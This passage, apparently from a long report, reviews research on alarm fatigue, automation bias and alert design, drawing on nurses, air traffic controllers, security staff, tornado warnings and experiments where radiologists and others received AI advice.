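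People sometimes respond to too many alerts by turning the alarm off, which affects everyone on the shift. Dillon and colleagues give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010. Its general gas alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew at night.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers also receive many alerts that they do not need. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a study for the FAA, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated the share of unneeded alerts among conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings.

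| Airspace | Unnecessary conflict alerts | Unnecessary altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| En route, between airports | 62% | 91% |
| Terminal, around airports | 44% | 61% |

Friedman-Berg and colleagues based these estimates on how long the alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. They treated the lack of a response as part of the evidence that an alert was unnecessary, so the estimates can't show that controllers were right to ignore an alert.

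Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested for a cry-wolf effect by comparing radar tracks before and after 495 conflict alerts in en-route airspace. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, names five facilities as the source and gives slightly different figures of 497 alerts, 47% of them false.

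Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as they should if they can tell which alerts are false. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. The researchers concluded that the alert software needed no major change.

Their explanation is that controllers often act before the alert. A controller watches the aircraft on radar and may change a flight's course well before the software detects a conflict. The alert then confirms a problem the controller is already solving, so past false alarms have little influence on what the controller does. When a conflict was hard to picture from the tracks, controllers relied more on the system to warn them and complied less with its alerts. This supports the explanation, because a controller's own view helps least in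 these cases.

The alerts were also true much more often than those on a hospital ward. If 28% to 58% were false, the PPV was between 42% and 72%, which is above the level at which people slowed down in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. The controllers may have shown no cry-wolf effect because their alerts were true often enough.

Conflict alerts in West African upper airspace were far less reliable. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, checked 315 alerts from 11 months and found that 313 were false. In 229 cases, the software had mistaken two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft. No incident occurred, but two valid alerts were too few to measure how well controllers responded to real ones.

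Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers, of whom 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 27% said they inhibited them. The system produced only about one alert a day, so controllers can turn against a system that rarely alerts them if its alerts are nearly always false. They also had other, more accurate tools for spotting conflicts early, which may be why ignoring the alerts did no visible harm.

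### Security guards and analysts

In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States stores uranium. Dillon and colleagues write that the intruders set off an alarm, which worked as designed, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the storage building then heard hammering on the wall and thought it was maintenance work.

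The intruders only wanted to splash blood on the building in protest, but thieves or saboteurs might have gained the same head start. The hammering was a second clue, independent of the sensors, but it did not help. At a site that has never had a break-in, a harmless explanation is nearly always right, and guards can accept one for each ambiguous clue in turn.

As evidence about alarm fatigue, Y-12 has the same weakness as the hospital deaths. It is one case, chosen because it ended badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often guards at such sites dismiss real intrusions.

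Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks, describe a similar flood of alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about alarm quality. The practitioners confirmed that false positives were very common and that people had to check alarms by hand. Most of these false positives were what the researchers call benign triggers. The tool had correctly detected the behaviour it was designed to detect, but that behaviour was legitimate in the organisation, as when an administrator runs a program that attackers also use. In the terms used here, these are nuisance alerts. The study relied on analysts' views of their alarms and did not measure how many attacks they overlook.

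### Tornado warnings

People at home receive tornado warnings far less often than nurses hear monitor alarms, and about three quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornadoes in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes were expected to kill 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. Unlike most field studies, it measures harm directly, but it does not show how the people who died responded to the warnings.

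Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents how they had responded to tornado warnings. People in counties with more false warnings were less likely to have taken protective action. But residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match their county's record, so the result is harder to explain as a conscious loss of trust.

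Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false warnings were more common were, if anything, more likely to take it. Both sets of surveys relied on what people said they did or would do. The death counts avoid that weakness, but places with many false warnings may also differ in housing, shelters or the time of day when tornadoes strike, and statistical adjustment may not remove all these differences.

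### Why the findings disagree

Independent information probably explains much of the difference between nurses and controllers. A controller sees the traffic whether or not an alert sounds, while a nurse in another room knows only that a monitor has gone off. The Philadelphia nurses responded quickly to actionable alarms when they had useful clues, such as the type of alarm or a patient's history. In experiments, students who could easily check an alert seldom ignored it, which also supports this explanation.

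Responding also demands more of some people than of others. A controller gives a radio instruction, and may already have given it, but a nurse must leave another patient. A family under a tornado warning must interrupt its evening, and a family in a mobile home may have to drive to a shelter. Responding also gets harder as workload rises. On the Philadelphia ward, nurses with a single patient responded faster than those with several, and students in the simulated chemical plant checked fewer alerts when they had an extra task.

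Feedback may also matter. A nurse who reaches the bedside usually finds out whether the alarm was real. A tornado damages a narrow strip of land, so most people in a warned county see nothing even when the warning is correct, and they may remember it as false. A guard at Y-12 could work for years without meeting a real intruder or seeing the harm that ignoring an alarm can do. No field study has varied any of these conditions separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

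We also cannot tell from observation alone whether false alarms cause slow responses. A ward may have both more alarms and slower nurses because it is busy. Slow responses can also cause more alarms, because a loose sensor can keep triggering them until a nurse reattaches it. The comparison of air traffic centres covered only five facilities, so differences in traffic or staffing could instead have hidden a real cry-wolf effect.

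A convincing test would reduce false alarms on some randomly chosen wards and compare how quickly nurses on those wards and the others answered actionable alarms. The test would be expensive because actionable alarms are rare. The Philadelphia researchers recorded 50 in 551 hours, so collecting 1,000 at that rate would take about 11,000 hours of video. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* cites a cost of more than $300 to record and analyse each hour, so the video would cost over $3 million.

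## When do people follow a wrong machine or stop looking?

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a detector. When a detector is nearly always right, people can instead let its output replace their own search and judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong alert or wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Both are more likely when people are busy and the machine has been right for a long time. A good detector's errors are also harder to find because they are rare, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

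### How attention links the two errors

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. This behavior can lead to omission or commission errors, but only when the machine is wrong.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey presented a model in which complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a reliable machine already covers. Each correct result slightly strengthens this tendency, until a noticeable failure reverses it. An operator who never looks at the underlying data will miss whatever the machine misses and cannot tell when an alert is wrong. But in some experiments, people opened the readings that contradicted the machine and still followed it, so the model also includes how carefully people think about what they see.

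Competing tasks can make people miss an automated system's failures. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They noticed about a third of the faults it failed to handle when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. In a follow-up experiment, volunteers who had only the engine to watch noticed nearly all of the failures.

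### The first experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran the founding experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

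The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one followed none.

Even so, the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it did not. If an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid.

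A second experiment tested whether adding another crew member would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The second student in each pair shared responsibility for watching the displays but also had to solve multiplication problems. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Across all crews, an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events were missed, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss only about 10%.

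Skitka cites earlier research in which people put less effort into a task when they shared it with others. The multiplication may also have distracted the second student. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the two students in a pair were clearly not independent safeguards.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied what happens the first time a trusted aid fails. Participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down.

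A detector's misses may still be as dangerous as its false alarms. A plant operator who expects a diagnosis can notice that it is missing and start looking for the fault. But when a detector misses a bomb or an intruder, the operator gets no alarm, just as when nothing is there.

### More automation, worse failures

*The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), a talk at NASA, says that the more a machine helps while it works, the more performance suffers when it fails.

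Eighteen experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation support the analogy. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and the degree of automation rises as the machine takes over more of this work. In a hospital, one machine might only draw attention to an abnormal reading, while another diagnoses the patient, recommends a treatment or controls the drug pump.

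In the combined analysis, people tended to perform better in routine operation when more was automated, but worse after a breakdown, when they had to take over the task themselves. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. People also tended to know less about the state of the system when more of it was automated.

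The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that included both machines that only analysed information and machines that also chose what to do. The correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown, which few of the six measured. These correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance changed. Many of the 18 experiments were too small to detect moderate effects. The results suggest that an operator who is only told to search a bag will cope worse with a detector's errors than one who sees the suspicious object and decides what to do about it.

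### Searching for something that rarely appears

Watching for a detector's misses is a monitoring job, and people do such jobs badly even without automation. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and were asked to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, comes partly from the strain of sustained attention and partly from observers demanding stronger evidence once they learn how rare the signals are.

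People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and others later found the same pattern, known as the prevalence effect, in newly trained airport screeners.

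When targets are rare, searchers need more evidence before reporting one, and they give up sooner on images that seem empty. The earlier rule for choosing the threshold that minimizes expected harm from errors also requires more evidence as targets become rarer, unless misses are harmful enough to outweigh the targets' rarity.

### Why a better detector can have a worse supervisor

As a detector improves, its errors become rarer, so its supervisor gets less practice at finding them and less reason to expect them. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases with 100 targets, a detector with a 90% hit rate leaves about one target in every 9,600 unflagged cases. Raising the hit rate to 99% leaves about one in every 75,000. A supervisor who checks 500 unflagged cases a day would come across a missed target about once in 19 working days at the 90% hit rate, and about once in 150 at 99%. The supervisor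 would also miss some of those targets because they look harmless.

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 targets and its supervisor finds 6 of those 10, so 4 get through. A better detector misses only 5, but its supervisor now expects so few misses that he finds just 1 of them, and 4 targets still get through. These catch rates are invented, but they show why a designer needs to measure how many targets get past the detector and supervisor together. The problem has a limit, because a detector that missed fewer than 4 targets would let fewer through even if nobody supervised it.

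There is evidence that people supervise a machine less well when it is consistently accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor's success with an early, error-prone detector is therefore weak evidence of how well the same person will supervise a more reliable successor, though this does not justify making a detector less reliable.

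### Experiments with AI advice

In the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

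| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures in the middle column include any help from correct suggestions, so the drop does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. A working system's error rate may also differ greatly from 12 in 40.

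More recent experiments have measured the problem in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to judge, before and after seeing AI advice, whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of each tissue sample. In 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to match the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers therefore report an automation-bias rate of 7%, which is 38 out of 560. The rate would be higher if they had counted only cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts made these errors, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

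Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. They then saw advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier images, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for the other group. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have made both groups less likely to follow it.

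The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the groups also differed in skill. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Many members of the public therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of ability.

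Experience also seemed to help in a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Residents at the higher level of training had about one-tenth the odds of automation bias of residents at the lower level. The sample was small, and the residents read written descriptions instead of real scans.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they do not know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Access to it almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, and people made more errors but felt more confident. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have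 reached alone. The advice was deliberately poor, so these results do not show whether a typical AI system would help or harm people overall.

### When is it sensible to follow the machine?

Following a machine that is usually right can be rational. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older AI model. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who used it, so a typical radiologist would have scored higher on these cases by copying all its answers.

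If two answers conflict and there is no way to investigate further, the sensible choice is the one more likely to be right, provided that both mistakes would be equally costly. Where a person can investigate, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than its expected benefit, as with alerts. For an unflagged case, that benefit is

(1 − NPV) × s × M

where M is the cost of a miss, as before, and s is the share of missed targets that a check would reveal. Suppose that a miss is again 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and a check finds half the missed targets. At a 90% hit rate, the running example gives a benefit of about 0.05 false alarms per check. At 99%, the benefit falls to about 0.007. A sensible operator will therefore check less often as a detector improves.

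Neville Moray argued in 2003 that a missed target does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks the data at the best possible rate will miss some events. A researcher has to compare how often people look with how often they should look. By that standard, an operator who looks too rarely is complacent even if they go years without missing a target.

Skitka's first experiment comes close to such a comparison. Students with the aid did not follow the moving target significantly better than students without it, as they should have if they had looked at the gauges less in order to concentrate on other work. They also found the experiment just as difficult, so they seem to have gained little by looking less. They estimated that the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy cannot explain why they followed it.

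To separate bias from sensible trust, researchers need to know what people would have answered alone. They can then count the correct answers that wrong advice spoils and the mistakes that right advice corrects. The pathologists' 38 harmful changes matter more because they made only 29 helpful ones. Reporting only how often people follow wrong advice leaves out the benefit of trusting the machine.

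It also helps to compare how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. These work like a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so they give a d′ for how well people distinguish good advice from bad. Someone who accepts everything shows no ability to tell them apart, however often the machine is right. Spitzer and colleagues' results allow this calculation for three kinds of output: a plain diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

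| What radiologists saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.8 |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.3 |

The figures cover cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong. For the list, they refer to its top diagnosis. They are rough because GPT-4 made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always on the same cases. The researchers also counted any diagnosis that matched GPT-4's as acceptance, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. Still, radiologists who saw the list were much worse at rejecting wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others.

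Rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice, but its frequency is easy to overstate. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The denominator for that figure is about as large as the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the figure appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

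### Which remedies work?

In Skitka's second experiment, telling students to check the machine did not significantly reduce errors, whether they learned in training that they must verify every instruction or saw the word "verify" beside each one. Students whose training described omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. However, they missed just as many events that the machine did not announce.

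Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests a narrower conclusion, that training does not help people notice events the machine misses. A trained person can check a specific instruction on the screen, but when the machine misses an event, nothing prompts them to check, even if they remember the danger.

Practice with actual failures seems more useful than a warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to manage faults in a simulated process plant. Those who experienced some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant data before accepting the aid's advice, though still not everything they should have. The experiment was too small to show how much such practice reduces commission errors.

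Searchers for rare targets may benefit from short bursts of practice in which targets are common and searchers learn at once whether they were right. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted searches for rare targets with such bursts, and searchers then missed fewer targets when targets were rare again. The bursts seem to have worked by making people more willing to report a target, so they also produced more false alarms.

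Accountability can make people check more carefully. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy. In the paper's own experiments, people who earned rewards for accuracy asked for AI advice less, overruled it more often and gave more correct answers, but they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without the AI. Rewards are less likely to help when people lack the time or evidence to check.

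Making corrections easier may help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a suggestion takes one click but rejecting it requires filling in a form, a reviewer has a reason to accept it even if it is wrong.

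Explanations have a mixed record. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. Part of this gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to explain its reasoning: it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it was not asked. The advantage over seeing only a diagnosis remained when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but not when they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did not reject wrong diagnoses more often. The explanations may have helped mainly by making correct advice more convincing.

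Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors introduced by the researchers. Half the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy and a coloured rating of the likely reliability of its answer in each case, based on the judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two additions separately. The coloured rating also gave physicians new information as well as a reminder to think, so the rating's success depends on whether the other models can spot the first one's errors.

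## What should an alert show, and how?

The coloured ratings in that trial showed physicians how far to trust the alert in each case, which most alerts don't do. An ordinary alert looks the same whether the evidence barely crosses the threshold or far exceeds it. A designer can add a grade, a link to the underlying data, a mark on the image, a probability or a distinctive sound. Designers have to guess how people will react to each addition, and some additions have worked poorly in experiments.

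### Grading alerts by likelihood

A likelihood alarm has two thresholds where a binary alert has one. Evidence that passes only the lower threshold produces a warning, often amber, and evidence that passes both produces an alarm, often red. In the running example of 100,000 cases with 100 targets, a binary detector set to catch 90% of the targets gives 4,370 alerts. Adding a second threshold at the point where the detector catches 50% divides them like this:

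| Grade | True | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| Warning | 40 | 4,145 | 1% |

The detector flags the same cases as before, but the operator can now respond immediately to 185 alarms and check the warnings when there is time. For an operator who ignores every warning, this system is no better than a binary detector with a higher threshold.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested them on just four people, who benefited only when they were busy. Clark and Bustamante later had 40 students monitor simulated aircraft engines. Graded alerts made the students' decisions more accurate, especially when malfunctions were rare.

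In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) gave 30 participants binary alerts and another 30 graded alerts in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and both detectors flagged the same 68, including 29 of the faulty ones. The graded detector divided these alerts into 16 alarms, 88% of which were true, and 52 warnings, 29% of which were true. Half of each group could also open a picture that settled whether a container was faulty.

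| Response | Binary alerts | Warnings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check available: repaired the container | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Check available: repaired it unchecked | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Check available: opened the picture | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Without the picture, people with graded alerts made significantly fewer wrong decisions. Wiczorek and Manzey write that the grades reduced both misses and false alarms, but the response rates imply that only false alarms fell. Acting on 67% of the binary alerts would repair about 19 faulty containers and 26 sound ones. Acting on nearly all the alarms and 31% of the warnings would repair about as many faulty containers but only 13 sound ones. Half of the faults the detector caught produced warnings rather than alarms, and people ignored most of those warnings, so the cry-wolf effect had shifted from alarms to warnings.

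Ignoring the warnings was reasonable in this game, because a container with a warning was no more likely to be faulty (29%) than one picked at random.

With the picture available, the two groups made equally few errors, but people with graded alerts completed more of the chemical orders, presumably because they accepted most alarms without checking. Wiczorek and Manzey also write that having the picture slowed the ordering task only for people with binary alerts, but the difference in slowing between the groups was far from statistically significant.

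### More grades or a stricter threshold?

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared a binary detector with detectors of three and four stages, counting the green light as the first stage. The four-stage detector split the warnings into amber, true half the time, and yellow, true 18% of the time. The 44 students could not check any of the warnings. They made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage detector and the most with the binary one. Again the gain came from fewer false alarms, with no significant change in misses.

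The students whose detector had four stages acted on every alarm and two thirds of the amber warnings, but on only 1 of the 34 yellow warnings. They behaved much as if the detector had a single threshold, set higher than the original. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages*, therefore added a binary detector with that higher threshold and tested 60 more students. Those who had it missed significantly fewer faults than any other group, although their detector missed the most faults. Every student in that group missed the same number, as they would if they had followed every alert.

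The response rates in the two experiments imply roughly these results for every 100 containers, 30 of them faulty:

| Detector | Alerts acted on | Faults missed | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 |
| Three stages | 28 of 68 | 13 | 11 |
| Four stages | 29 of 68 | 10 | 9 |
| Binary, high threshold | 34 of 34 | 7 | 11 |

With the high threshold, the detector flagged fewer faults but the students and detector together caught more, as in the earlier example with invented response rates. But the scoring encouraged this result, because students lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm, so an alert with a PPV of 43% was not worth acting on. If they had lost far more points for a miss, they would probably have followed more of the alerts, and with the low threshold they could have repaired up to 29 of the 30 faulty containers.

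Zirk and colleagues doubt that manufacturers will risk being blamed for more misses, and recommend four stages as a compromise. They see a better case for strict thresholds in medicine, where many problems develop gradually and a stricter alarm may just come later rather than miss the problem. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better*, tested 48 people and found that four and five stages both led to more correct decisions than three, but found no difference between four and five.

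However, graded advice can also lead to worse detection than binary advice. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search subway baggage images with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student worked with binary advice ("Danger" or "Safe") and with graded advice that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The format made no significant difference at 70% or 80%. At 90%, the students' d′ was 1.87 with graded advice and slightly above the detector's own 2.56 with binary advice.

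Zhou suggests that when a detector is nearly always right, extra messages only add confusion. Chance is at least as likely to explain the drop in d′, since each reliability level had just six students. The drop corresponds to roughly ten more errors per 100 bags, but at 90% reliability only 16 bags in 100 received an uncertain message. Those messages could account for the drop only if students got nearly all of those bags wrong.

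In all of these plant and subway experiments, 30% of cases had targets. If only 1 container in 100 had been faulty, the plant's red alarm would have been correct 14% of the time instead of 88%. A designer who copies thresholds from such a study to a system where targets are much rarer will get red alarms that people soon learn to doubt.

### Access to the evidence

Experiments by Manzey and colleagues showed that people who can check alerts quickly seldom ignore them unless they are busy. To check an alert, people need the raw data rather than only the detector's conclusion. A nurse, for example, needs to see the heart trace and the state of the sensor, but a phone alert that says "monitor" shows neither. The data must also leave little doubt about whether the alert is correct. Wiczorek and Manzey describe a 2008 experiment by Bustamante in which people with graded alerts gained nothing from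 checking gauges, because the readings still left at least 12% uncertainty.

Controllers also need to see why an alert has appeared. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) gives the example of a low-altitude warning for an aircraft that is descending fast but whose pilot plans to level off at a safe height. The controller may mistake this nuisance alert for an error. If the display showed the predicted path, the controller could see at once that the system had wrongly assumed the descent would continue.

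How long a check can take depends mostly on the number of alerts. In the running example, checking all 4,370 alerts takes 12 hours at ten seconds each and 73 hours at one minute each. Slow checks can also cancel the advantage of graded alerts. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alerts were no better than binary ones when checks took longer.

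People may also use an easy check more than the designer intended. In an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, when the perceived risk was high, a detector prone to false alarms led people to re-check more often after both alerts and silence. A designer who plans only for checks after alerts will underestimate how much checking people do.

### Boxes and arrows

Many detectors mark the place where they have found something. The benefit is easy to calculate for someone who searches *n* similar objects one at a time. On average, the searcher finds the target after looking at half of them, so the search takes

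time = a + nT/2

where T is the time spent on each object and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct pointer reduces this to a + T.

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested three kinds of cue with 56 students who wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the real room. The students studied a picture of an object built from toy blocks, then looked for it among 48 similar ones. Sometimes they had no help, and sometimes they had an arrow that pointed to the object as they turned their heads, a small map that marked its position, or an icon that showed what it looked like. For half of the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials it indicated a lookalike, and the students were supposed to report that the real target was absent.

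The arrow was the fastest aid. When it was right, students chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 65% when they had no cue. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only 13% of the time, and they did about as badly with a wrong map. The icon made searches slower than having no cue, but it kept the target's appearance in view, and its errors misled students less often. Warden and colleagues report students' accuracy with a wrong icon as 43% in one part of their paper and 57% in another.

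Even with these errors, students with the arrow were right about 76% of the time overall. If the same rates held, the arrow would start to do harm once it was wrong in almost a third of cases. But each student saw only two wrong arrows, and noticing that something is missing is hard in itself, so the 13% is only a rough measure of how blindly students followed the arrow.

A mark can also make people miss targets that the detector was not built to find. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives while an explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas. For one group, all the mistaken frames fell on harmless bags. For the other groups, some or all of them fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere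 in the image, and the detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower. Misplaced frames appeared on at most half of the knife images, so the drop on those images was probably larger.

The screeners recognised many of the frames as mistaken, so they were not simply fooled. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Detection of bombs did not suffer. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every framed bag for a further search and having screeners keep inspecting the whole image for other weapons.

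Marks on medical images can widen or narrow a reader's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues recorded the eye movements of three radiologists who read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected tumours. When a box was correct, the radiologists looked at the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner, but took 4.9 seconds longer over the image and examined more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study by Gommers and others in which readers examined less of the breast when they had AI marks, though their accuracy improved.

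The longer reading times may partly reflect practice, because all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and then again without them at least two weeks later. The errors are more informative. On 12 healthy images with a false box, the radiologists gave 31 correct readings out of 36 without the boxes and 23 with them. Most of that drop came from one radiologist, who agreed with the display on 95% of all images.

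### Probabilities, confidence and explanations

A display can also show the probability of a target as a number. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, over a series of simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, given a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, but adding the probability of freezing improved both. Like a graded alert, the number let people distinguish a marginal warning from a near-certain one, but it did not require a cutoff between them to be set in advance.

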